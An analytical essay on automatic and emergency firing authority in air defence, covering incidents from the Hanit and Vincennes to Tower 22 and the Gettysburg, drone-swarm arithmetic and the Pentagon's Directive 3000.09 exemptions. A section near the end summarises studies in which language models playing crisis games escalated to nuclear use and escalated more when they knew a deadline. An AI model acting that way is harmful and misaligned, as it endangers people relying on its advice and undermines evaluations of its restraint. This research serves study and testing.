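On 14 July 2006, in the first days of Israel's war with Hezbollah, a C-802 anti-ship missile struck the stern of the corvette INS *Hanit* about ten miles off the coast of Lebanon, killing four sailors. The ship was well equipped to stop it, with 64 Barak interceptor missiles, a Phalanx gun, decoys and jammers (U.S. Naval Institute, 2006).

None of the ship's defences helped, because the crew had not activated them. According to Ynet's *IDF source*, the Navy said this was because it had not known that Hezbollah had the C-802 missile. A warning about the missile would presumably have led the Navy to order the defences on. The captain could also have had them turned on as a precaution against unexpected threats, but he may not have known that they were off. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing Defense News, reported that an electronic warfare officer had put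 the active defences on standby without telling him.

Israeli investigators changed their view of who was at fault. The Navy's first inquiry, which Globes reported within about a week, blamed only the lack of intelligence. It concluded that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, because nobody had defined an anti-ship missile threat in advance. A committee under Brigadier General Nir Maor then reinvestigated. Kessner's *Committee* quotes the army's summary of its findings, which called the forces' performance "deficient" and attributed this to a poor understanding of the operational situation. The committee also cited a major intelligence flaw and recommended no sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intel. flaw to blame in INS Hanit attack*. The Jerusalem Post's *Halutz wont oust Navy officers* reported that the military still reprimanded the ship's commander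 and that the officer who had deactivated the Barak system lost his post.

The intelligence failure may also have been a failure to communicate. StrategyPage (2006), a military news site and not a strong source, reported that military intelligence had told the Navy's intelligence branch about the missiles three years earlier, and that the branch had not made sure the ships' commanders knew.

A rule that lists the weapons an enemy is believed to have will fail when that belief is wrong, whether a crew or an automatic weapon applies it. A rule based on motion avoids this problem, because a fast, low object heading for the ship is dangerous whoever owns it, but it can miss a missile that flies below its minimum speed. The sample rule that Prengaman and colleagues give requires at least 500 knots, or about 257 metres per second. StrategyPage puts the C-802 at about 250 metres per second. If that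 figure is right, the missile was about 7 metres per second too slow for the sample rule to cover it. Lowering the minimum to 400 knots would cover the missile, but it would also cover more of the Israeli jets that were flying over Lebanon that week.

The crew probably did not need an automatic mode. At 250 metres per second, a missile takes a little over a minute to cover ten miles, which leaves time for a manual decision if someone is watching and the interceptors are on. According to a press report reposted on StrategyPage, the ship's radar had a fault that shortened its range but would still have detected the missile at this distance if the crew had operated it properly.

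### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. Most of the base's 350 troops were asleep.

The first explanation was that the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for an American surveillance drone that was returning at the same time. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* reported this the next day, citing two unnamed officials who described preliminary findings. If the officials were right, the restriction was the ordinary rule against shooting at one's own aircraft, and the defenders needed some way to tell the drones apart, such as a flight schedule or a set return route.

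A military assessment a week later concluded instead that American forces had probably not detected the drone at all, perhaps because it flew so low, according to a Washington Post report republished by UAS Vision. The outpost had no weapon that could shoot a drone down and relied on electronic warfare systems, which try to disable a drone or push it off course. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because a crew cannot misidentify a drone it has not detected, although an operator expecting a friendly drone might have ignored a faint radar return. The story of the mix-up should therefore not serve as a standard example of an identification rule that led to deaths.

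The Army's full investigation came out the following year and ran to more than 4,500 pages, but the Army withheld over half of them, according to The Washington Post's *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*. The investigators concluded that the attack was most likely preventable and blamed failures ranging from complacency and indecisiveness to negligence (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Iran Times' *Drone Attack That Killed 3 US Troops in Jordan* (2025) noted that there had been signs that morning that an attack might be imminent.

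Automation would have removed the indecisiveness at Tower 22, but a computer could only have switched on the jammers, which do little against a drone that follows a stored route without a radio link. The most important decision came earlier, when officials judged the outpost to be at lower risk than other bases in the region and sent the additional defences elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft points to an apparent contradiction, since the investigators faulted the outpost's leaders for not appreciating the risk, yet the military may have denied the troops better radar and air defences months before the attack.

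### USS Gravely

Two days after the attack on Tower 22, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down. The statement from CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, mentions no injuries or damage and does not describe how the ship stopped the missile. Four American officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship and that the ship used its Phalanx gun, which no ship had needed before in that campaign. Earlier intercepts were at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

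A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last nautical mile in about six seconds. A crew that needed 15 seconds to decide would have been too late, so the gun may well have been in automatic mode. But an operator who had followed the missile for the previous half-minute could have been ready to fire manually. No published account establishes which happened. A defence official confirmed the distance and the use of the gun to Navy Times (2024) but declined to explain why the ship had not stopped the missile farther out with its longer-range weapons.

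The *Gravely* case is therefore weak evidence for automatic fire, but good evidence for the value of readiness. The Houthis had fired dozens of drones and missiles at ships in the area, so the *Gravely*'s crew had good reason to expect another attack, unlike the crews of the *Stark* and the *Hanit*. The engagement was also a near miss in which something went wrong with the ship's outer defences, and a wider exception for the gun would not explain or correct that problem.

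### Mass drone attacks

A crew facing one missile has one decision to make, but defenders in Ukraine and Russia now face hundreds of drones in a night. An attack that size can require more shots than people can approve in time, even if everyone is alert and every weapon works.

Suppose a gun crew detects drones at 10 km and needs 15 seconds to approve each shot. Ukraine's long-range drones cruise at about 150 km/h, according to La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day*, a reprinted Associated Press report from November 2026. At that speed, a group that arrives together takes four minutes to reach the crew, who can approve 16 shots. At twice the speed they can approve only 8. In general, the number of drones a defence can engage is at most the smaller of

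k × t / τ and S

where k is the number of people approving shots, t is the time the drones take to arrive, τ is the time per decision and S is the number of shots available in that time. If 30 slow drones arrive and the battery has 40 shots, approval is the bottleneck, and switching to automatic could raise the number engaged from 16 to 30. With only 10 shots, it would change nothing.

Both sides report that the attacks have become very large. Russia's military said it shot down 1,336 drones in one night, though nobody has independently verified the number. Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that as a rule of thumb 10% of drones get through. If the Russian count is right and represents 90% of the drones launched, about 150 reached their targets that night.

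Faster drones make the problem worse. *Russia's New Jet Drones Are Four Times Harder to Stop* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) reports that Ukraine intercepts more than 90% of Russia's propeller drones but only about 60% of its jet-powered ones, which fly roughly twice as fast. Russia launched about 2,800 of the jet drones in August 2026, up from 1,500 in July. A shorter decision time would help against them, but the lower interception rate does not show that slow approval is the cause. Faster targets are also harder to track and hit, and they can outrun some of Ukraine's interceptor drones, which *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes as a central part of the country's response.

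Ukraine's military reported stopping 476 of 496 drones but only 4 of 24 Iskander-M ballistic missiles in one night of attacks, according to the Zambian Observer's *Ukraine Intercepts Most Drones, but Ballistic Missiles Remain a Major Challenge*. Patriot crews already tend to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles. If Ukrainian crews do the same, the low success rate against these missiles has more to do with the number and quality of interceptors than with permission to fire.

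Russian defenders fired freely during a large Ukrainian attack on Moscow in June 2026 but still failed to stop it. *How Ukraine broke through Russia's air defenses* (Kent, Gak and colleagues, 2026) describes soldiers launching shoulder-fired missiles from a highway busy with traffic. Another Russian missile apparently missed its target and blew up an oil storage tank. Experts interviewed for the article blamed the failure on air defences built to stop aircraft and missiles rather than drones. Ukraine had also spread Russia's defences thin by attacking many places, and had spent years destroying launchers and radars.

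None of these reports gives the number of drones that escaped because a person was too busy to approve a shot, which is the number needed to justify an automatic mode. A force could estimate it by counting, in its own logs, the drones that came within range of a loaded weapon while operators were still dealing with others. Before adopting an automatic mode, it could also try less drastic remedies, such as adding operators or letting one approval cover a whole formation, which counts as selecting a specific group of targets under the American directive.

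### Would wider automatic authority have helped?

The causes of the three deadly failures can be separated as follows.

| | Firing criterion | Readiness | Detection | Judgement and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark* | Broad enough, according to the inquiry | Gun on standby, posts empty, ship on the wrong heading | Radar tracked the aircraft; lookouts saw a missile | Watch missed the turn and delayed the warning |
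| *Hanit* | Anti-ship missiles not on the list of threats | Defences deactivated | Radar probably adequate but badly operated | Poor grasp of the situation |
| Tower 22 | Unclear | No weapon able to shoot down a drone | Drone probably undetected | Complacency and indecisiveness |

Only the *Hanit* has a clear fault in the first column, and even there the omission mattered because it led people to leave the defences off. Slow approval is a real danger against a missile that arrives 20 seconds after it crosses the horizon, but none of the three attacks is a clear example of it. The *Stark* comes closest, since the officer in charge called for a captain who did not answer. But the second-in-command was in the same room, with written authority to direct that officer in an emergency, and he gave no orders either.

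Supporters of automation reasonably reply that a gun in automatic by default would protect a ship from the lapses that the inquiries describe, because an empty chair matters much less when the weapon does not need an operator. This holds for the *Hanit*, whose Phalanx might have fired if someone had left it on, and partly for the *Stark*, subject to the doubt about the gun's arc. But the gun would then stay in automatic during months of routine patrols, near the low-flying aircraft that worried Captain Brindel.

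A rule could instead make the preparations automatic and leave the decision to fire to a person, so that a false alarm would do much less harm. Whenever an aircraft on an attack profile came within 40 miles, the crew would have to fill every post, take the gun off standby and turn the ship so that the gun could fire. Under the threshold formula from the previous section, a much smaller chance of attack justifies these preparations than justifies firing. Suppose that an unnecessary alert is as bad, in fatigue and fuel, as losing a thousandth of a life, and that being ready saves 20 lives in a real attack. The alert is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.001/20.001, or about 1 in 20,000. Iraq had flown 330 missions without attacking an American warship, but that record could not rule out a risk this small. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still have been as high as about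 1 in 110.

Such a rule would not have helped Tower 22, which needed a better radar and a weapon to fire. It also works only if the crew follows it. The *Stark* already had procedures for identifying and warning aircraft, but its watch did not use them until after the first missile had been launched.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Navies investigate when a missile kills sailors, but not when a crew holds fire and an aircraft flies harmlessly past, so a collection of missed threats makes restraint look worse than it is. If all 330 Iraqi missions had come close to American ships, a rule that wrongly fired on 1% of them would have shot down about three aircraft from a country the United States was not fighting.

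## When the exception is triggered too easily

After the attack on the *Stark*, the United States told its captains more clearly that they could fire first. Less than fourteen months later, another American warship in the Persian Gulf shot down an airliner with 290 people aboard. American crews have since shot down three American or British jets that they or their computers had misidentified as missiles.

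### USS Vincennes

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) opens with a review by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, and that the revised rules "clarified their authority to take positive protective measures when hostile intent was manifested". A ship still had to identify an aircraft positively before firing at it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A separate order required ships to label every track that came from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

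On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, and its normal route to Dubai led almost straight towards the ship. The *Vincennes* detected it 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, a sailor checking its transponder reported a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The captain, Will Rogers, got permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored further warnings. When it reached 20 miles he waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The crew kept radioing warnings and got no answer. Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the first detection, and two missiles hit the Airbus 8 miles from the ship, killing everyone aboard.

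The ship's Aegis system had tracked the flight correctly throughout. Analysts later compared its tapes with the crew's reports and recollections.

| | Crew | Aegis tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Military code of an F-14 | Civilian code only |
| Height | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Off its route and in an attack profile | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor |

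People, rather than the ship's automated systems, decided to fire on the Airbus. Aegis did not classify the plane as an F-14, and Crowe pointed out that the system's makers had never advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. One of the ship's automatic identification rules labelled unknown tracks as assumed enemies, but only above 55,000 feet and at 1,150 knots or more, an altitude and speed no Airbus can reach. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but its hold-fire control was on.

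The false transponder reading probably came from another aircraft. The device accepts replies only from a certain distance, and the operator has to adjust that distance by hand as the target moves. He seems to have left it set on Bandar Abbas, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

Crowe called the error about height the most puzzling mistake of all. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height, so he relied on what people told him. One sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his console showed it climbing. The officer who passed this on to the captain had the same figures on his own console but did not look at them. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects information that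 does not fit.

On the tapes, the height of 7,800 feet that two of the crew remembered appears only after the missiles had hit, so they may have been recalling the wreck as it fell. The Airbus had changed track number early in its flight, and another ship's data briefly put the old number on a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. Someone on the *Vincennes* called up the old number for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. This may be a coincidence, since the tapes did not record what the captain's and senior officers' consoles showed.

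General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last mistaken report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Crowe thought this unlikely. He listed what Captain Rogers could not discount: the ship was already fighting Iranians, and the aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship, gave off no identifying signals and did not answer warnings, and there was little time. Crowe wrote that Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise", and that this proof never came.

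If Crowe was right, the exception was far too easy to trigger, because an airliner could meet every condition on his list by flying normally and failing to answer the radio. A computer applying the same conditions would also have fired, even with perfect data on height and speed. Crist seems to have seen part of this problem, since he ordered a correction to the instruction to label all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

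Better evidence was available. An officer on the *Vincennes* called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS *Sides*, 18 miles away, two sailors identified the track as a regular airline flight, though the officer they told does not remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships and the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. His decision was also easier because it was not flying towards his ship.

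The timetable listed ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day, though some were probably legs of the same journey. F-14s had flown about one patrol a day from there over the previous week, so a departing aircraft was more likely to be an airliner. But the F-14 patrol had begun at 07:00 GMT on each of the previous two days, and the Airbus, running late, took off at 06:47, a time that was also consistent with a patrol.

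A call to air traffic control might have settled the question, but American ships in the Gulf each had only one radio that could reach civilian frequencies, and they kept it on the distress channel. Changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour. The warnings on that channel gave a course, speed and position but did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran because, he said, its boats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, changes that address the misreading more than the rule.

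### The Patriot losses of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a computer made the initial mistake. Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's computer had queried the aircraft's transponder and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both airmen.

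The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found a chain of weaknesses:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide and were therefore very broad. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, which may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit.
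- The battery could check encrypted replies, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had little information about other aircraft nearby.
- Trainers had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not concentrated on false alarms.

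The British inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the inquiry found that the crew had obeyed the rules. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators also found the firing to be "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". The British inquiry blamed the rules, which it said were not robust enough to stop a battery from shooting a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

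On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, identified in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew had kept its launchers on standby to prevent an automatic launch. When the track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers as a precaution. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without an order to fire.

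In this account, the officer thought he was only preparing the weapon, but he was also removing the last restriction on it. The previous section suggested letting alarms trigger preparations automatically while a person decides whether to fire. That is safe only if no preparatory step can also release the weapon. The launcher's readiness and the permission to fire need separate controls.

*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, July 2003) reported on an Army briefing that recommended operating Patriot manually and urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which here means batteries cut off from headquarters. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

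Both recommendations have drawbacks. The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It also expected batteries to come under more pressure in future wars, with missiles and aircraft attacking together. Manual operation would then be harder to sustain.

### USS Jarrett

In February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm missile at allied ships off Kuwait. The battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The frigate USS *Jarrett* had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Several rounds hit the *Missouri*, a few miles away, but killed nobody. A British destroyer shot down the missile.

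The emergency was real, and an automatic gun was a reasonable precaution, but the exception allowed the gun to fire at objects other than the one that had created the emergency. A Phalanx is blocked from firing in directions that would endanger its own ship. Protecting a neighbouring ship in the same way is harder, because the blocked directions would have to change as the two ships move.

### USS Gettysburg

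On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. According to a Business Insider report reposted by Ubirata Online, the crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis in Yemen. They fired at both jets and targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing. The two airmen in the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second missed and fell into the sea.

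The *Gettysburg*'s crew had good reason to expect missiles. The carrier's group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier and had launched its first strikes on the Houthis hours before. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. But the strikes meant that friendly jets would soon be returning. The higher chance of attack should have lowered the threshold for firing only if the crew could rule out that a target was one of those jets.

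The U.S. Navy released its investigation a year later. The Navy blamed too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. Failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training also contributed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw what was happening too late to use it.

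The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reported that officials considered the loss preventable despite the Houthi threat. The Navy did not list an automatic mode firing by itself among the causes. Like the *Vincennes* case, this one is therefore a warning that human decisions can be unreliable when the people making them have poor information and little practice together.

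### Criteria written for the worst case

A designer who does not know which missiles an enemy has may write a rule that covers every possible type. The Patriot rule was this broad, which mattered because a transponder was also faulty.

Suppose there are ten types of anti-radiation missile, and each type's flight profile matches 1 friendly flight in 5,000 at some point. If the profiles do not overlap, a rule covering all ten would match 82 of the 41,000 flights over Iraq. If 2% of transponders fail to answer, one or two of those flights would also look hostile electronically. A rule covering only the two types that the enemy is thought to own would match about 16 flights, and the chance that at least one of them had a silent transponder would be a little under 30%. These figures are invented, but they show how two modest weaknesses can produce an accident when a force flies often enough.

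The British inquiry's advice to list only the missiles the enemy is known to have would make the exception harder to trigger, but it is risky when the enemy may have others. Israel's navy made a similar assumption about Hezbollah's missiles, and the *Hanit* was hit by one that nobody expected. Each inquiry gave sensible advice for the case it examined, but a rule based on either case would have failed in the other.

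A better rule could allow firing at once when a track matches a missile the enemy is known to own. A track that matches only some other missile could trigger an alarm and give the battery's crew a short time to look for a change of course, call headquarters or switch off the radar so that a homing missile loses its signal. Switching off the radar may not work, because some anti-radiation missiles remember where the signal came from. Even so, a battery with a minute to respond has time to wait 20 seconds, and the Tornado crew would probably have survived if the battery had waited.

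Returning aircraft are a particular problem for criteria based on motion. The Tornado was descending towards a base in Kuwait and the F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier, so all were approaching what the defenders were protecting. Safe return routes help, but the Tornado was following the published speed and height for its return. That procedure did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

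### Deference to the machine and to colleagues

Requiring a person's approval reduces errors only if that person checks the evidence. Suppose an operator independently examines the evidence in one case in ten, spots 90% of the errors in those cases, and accepts the computer's label in the rest. Although a person formally approves every shot, approval then prevents only 9% of false engagements, compared with 90% if the operator examined every case.

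Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive trust in a computer's advice. The Patriot crew's training encouraged this bias, but the crew also had no data link to headquarters and so had little information that could have contradicted the screen. If the warning had been correct and the crew had distrusted it, they might have died. Telling operators to be more sceptical would mostly make them slower unless they also had other information to check the warnings against.

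On the *Vincennes*, the crew deferred to one another rather than to the computer, which was right. The officer who advised the captain later explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data on his screen did not mean anything to him then. He needed a display that made the aircraft's climb impossible to miss, or a rule that somebody must read the altitude from a console before the captain turns the firing key. Giving people more authority over the computer would not have helped him.

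Training could address both problems if it included false alarms. Crews mostly practise against attacks, and a trainee who fires at everything will do well in an exercise where everything is hostile. In some exercises, the computer could mislabel an airliner or a colleague could call out the wrong height. A navy could then measure how often crews catch these errors and use that figure to judge how much protection human approval provides.

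### One error that looks like many reports

When people repeat a mistake over a network, others can take the repetition for confirmation. On the *Vincennes*, many people heard "F-14" over the internal circuits, and several thought it came from the ship's signals intelligence team, which denied making the report. Two or three voices naming the same aircraft sounded to a listener like separate pieces of evidence.

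The *Vincennes* then wrongly told the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal* that the track was an F-14, and the *Forrestal* replied that it held the track too. But the carrier's own radar aircraft never detected the Airbus by radar, transponder or electronic emissions. The carrier was probably seeing data that other ships had sent over the shared link.

Rogers also asked his superior in Bahrain for approval before firing. The admiral had no time to verify the report from the *Vincennes* and could only judge whether the captain's description justified firing. He agreed, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Senior approval can catch mistakes in identification only if the senior officer has separate information or the right to ask where a label came from. Software could help by attaching the source to each label, so that the network would transmit "F-14, one transponder reading, not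 repeated" instead of "F-14".

### Deception

An enemy who knows roughly what triggers an exception may try to trigger it. Decoys can draw fire, use up ammunition or distract a crew from the real attack, and the *Jarrett* incident shows that even a friendly ship's decoys can fool an automatic gun. A weapon set to fire at anything resembling a missile is especially vulnerable, because a decoy only has to look like a missile to the sensor. Limiting the number of shots and requiring two different kinds of sensor reduce the danger, but both can also delay the response to a real missile.

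An attacker can also deceive by trying to look harmless. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and flew along civilian routes, and Iraqi aircraft followed air routes on missions to attack ships. This is one reason Crowe gave little weight to the Airbus's position in an air corridor, where he thought an attacker would probably prefer to be.

Attackers that imitate airliners make real airliners less safe. Suppose 95% of airliners transmit a civilian code. If only 5% of attackers do so, an airliner is 19 times as likely as an attacker to transmit it. If half of attackers do so, an airliner is only about twice as likely. The code, an airliner's best evidence of innocence, loses most of its value even though the airliner has done nothing differently. Defenders then need evidence that is harder to imitate, such as air traffic control's account of when the flight took off.

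### Two defences that react to each other

The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident in Iraq, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery, so being tracked looked like the start of an attack.

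A person chose to fire here, but the incident shows how two automatic weapons could start a battle. If each side's exception applies when the other side's radar locks on, one false track can make the first weapon lock on and trigger the second weapon's exception. The second weapon then fires, and its shot justifies a real response from the first.

Suppose that each action provokes one further action with probability r. The expected number of actions after a single mistake, counting the first, is

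1 / (1 − r)

An incident averages two actions and usually ends quickly when r is 0.5, but it averages ten actions when r is 0.9. Automatic exceptions on both sides tend to raise r because nobody pauses to ask whether the other side has also made a mistake. A stop command helps less than usual because each commander can stop only one of the two weapons.

The risk would fall if being tracked allowed a weapon to warn, move or jam but not to shoot, but a pilot facing a real missile battery would lose several seconds. Friendly forces can reduce the risk with less of a drawback by loading each side's radar signatures into the other's warning equipment and sharing the positions of batteries. Rivals are unlikely to exchange that information.

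Rivals may want their exceptions to look automatic. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites earlier experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more credible because they reduce human control. A government might therefore build, or claim to have built, a defence that it cannot easily call off. This could deter a deliberate attack, but it would make an accidental one more dangerous.

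### Language models in simulated crises

None of the weapons in these cases used a language model. But militaries are interested in using language models for advice and planning, so researchers have begun to test how the models behave in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries that interacted over 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. All five models they tested, which are now old, showed some escalation that was hard to predict.

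For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, a model could signal one intention and then take a different action, with options ranging from concessions to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to give way, even when it was losing.

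GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost them, but when it knew the game would end on a particular turn, it escalated much more and won most of the time. A test of its restraint that used only open-ended games would have been badly misleading.

The deadline changed GPT-5.2's incentives, because a player who will lose on the last turn has little to gain from waiting and less retaliation to fear. This differs from the deadline on the *Vincennes*, where Captain Rogers had little time to find out what the aircraft was before he fired. GPT-5.2 knew who its opponent was and had as much time as it needed to write out its reasoning on each turn. The result is therefore evidence that a stated end point can make a model more aggressive, but it does not show that a model misreads sensor data when hurried.

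The games have other limits as evidence about weapons. There were only twenty-one, and fewer for each model and type of deadline. Models played only against models, so the results do not show whether people would have been more careful in the same scenarios. The models also received all their information as text, and a model that treats a written exercise as fiction may act differently when it controls something real. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

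An experiment closer to an emergency exception would give a model a series of radar tracks, most of them harmless, and ask it whether to fire, wait or request more information. The researchers could shorten the time available and add a colleague's false report of an F-14, then count false engagements and missed threats. They could include the record of Flight 655 with the date and place disguised, since a model that recognised it could draw the answer from its training data.

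## Emergency exemptions and waivers in law and policy

Someone must approve a gun with an automatic mode before a captain can switch it to automatic. In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs that approval and makes its own allowances for emergencies. An exemption excludes a class of weapons from a requirement for as long as they stay in the class. A waiver is a named official's decision to set a requirement aside in a particular case. Neither permits anyone to fire, because the rules of engagement cover that, but both affect which automatic weapons reach a crew and who has checked them beforehand.

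### The exemption for supervised defence

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded for operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

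Since 2012, the directive has exempted operator-supervised weapons that provide local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but it defines neither kind of attack. A natural reading is that a time-critical attack arrives before a person can approve a shot, as when a missile hits 20 seconds after crossing the horizon. A saturation attack would then involve more targets than the available people can approve in time, such as 30 slow drones against a crew that has time to approve only 16 shots.

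The exemption depends on the weapon's intended use, so it applies without a finding that an attack is under way. A gun designed to shoot down missiles close to a ship qualifies at the design stage, and an attack does not widen the exemption once the gun is in service. The directive requires American combatant commanders to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt uses without specific senior approval. Without that approval, a captain could not send an exempt defensive system to hunt for patrol boats autonomously just because the battle was going badly.

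### What changed in 2023

The table shows which weapons need the senior review under each version of the directive.

| Weapon | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that defends its own crewed ship from missiles | No | No |
| Supervised gun that defends another crewed ship from missiles over a network | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel | Yes | No |
| Unsupervised jammer used against drones | No | No |
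| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised drone that hunts for tanks | Yes | Yes |

The Department of Defense's 2012 text exempted supervised defensive weapons "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 text exempts them only against "materiel targets", meaning military equipment and supplies. Neither version bans weapons that select people, but these weapons lose the exemption and need the senior officials' approval.

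The new wording gives little protection to people inside equipment. Crewed aircraft and crewed patrol boats are materiel, so a supervised gun that selects one as a target can still be exempt. The change may narrow the exemption slightly by excluding buildings, which are not human but do not normally count as materiel either.

The exemption from review for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, added in 2023, is looser than the one for weapons that defend crewed ships. A weapon that defends a crewed ship is exempt only if its purpose is local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. For a weapon that defends a drone, the Department of Defense's current text omits both conditions and requires only that an operator supervise the weapon, that the targets be materiel, and that the drone be operationally deployed. The drafters may have reasoned that a drone has nobody aboard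 to fight back.

Suppose a patrol boat with four people aboard comes alongside an armed sea drone. If only lives count, a missed threat does no harm, so the threshold formula F/(F + M) gives 100% and the drone should never fire. Treating the loss of the drone as equivalent to a tenth of a life lowers the threshold only to about 98%. The rules of engagement may well forbid the shot anyway. But since 2023 the directive has not required a senior review, which would have been a good occasion to ask how the weapon distinguishes a boarding party from an attack.

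### Duties that remain without senior review

An exempt weapon does not need approval from the three officials, but almost every other requirement in the directive still applies. Its design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must also undergo realistic testing and stay within the limits on time and area described earlier. The service that buys it must arrange a legal review and certify that operators have been trained. Anyone who uses it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

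The Pentagon's normal rules for buying equipment also apply, and under the 2023 directive those rules must require a written determination that the weapon is exempt. The service should record this determination before formal development and again before fielding.

An exemption removes scrutiny from outside the service that wants the weapon. The directive names no outside official who must agree that a weapon is exempt. It set up a working group that can advise on the question, with members from the testing office, the general counsel's office and the Joint Staff, but the group advises only when asked, and a service in a hurry has little reason to ask.

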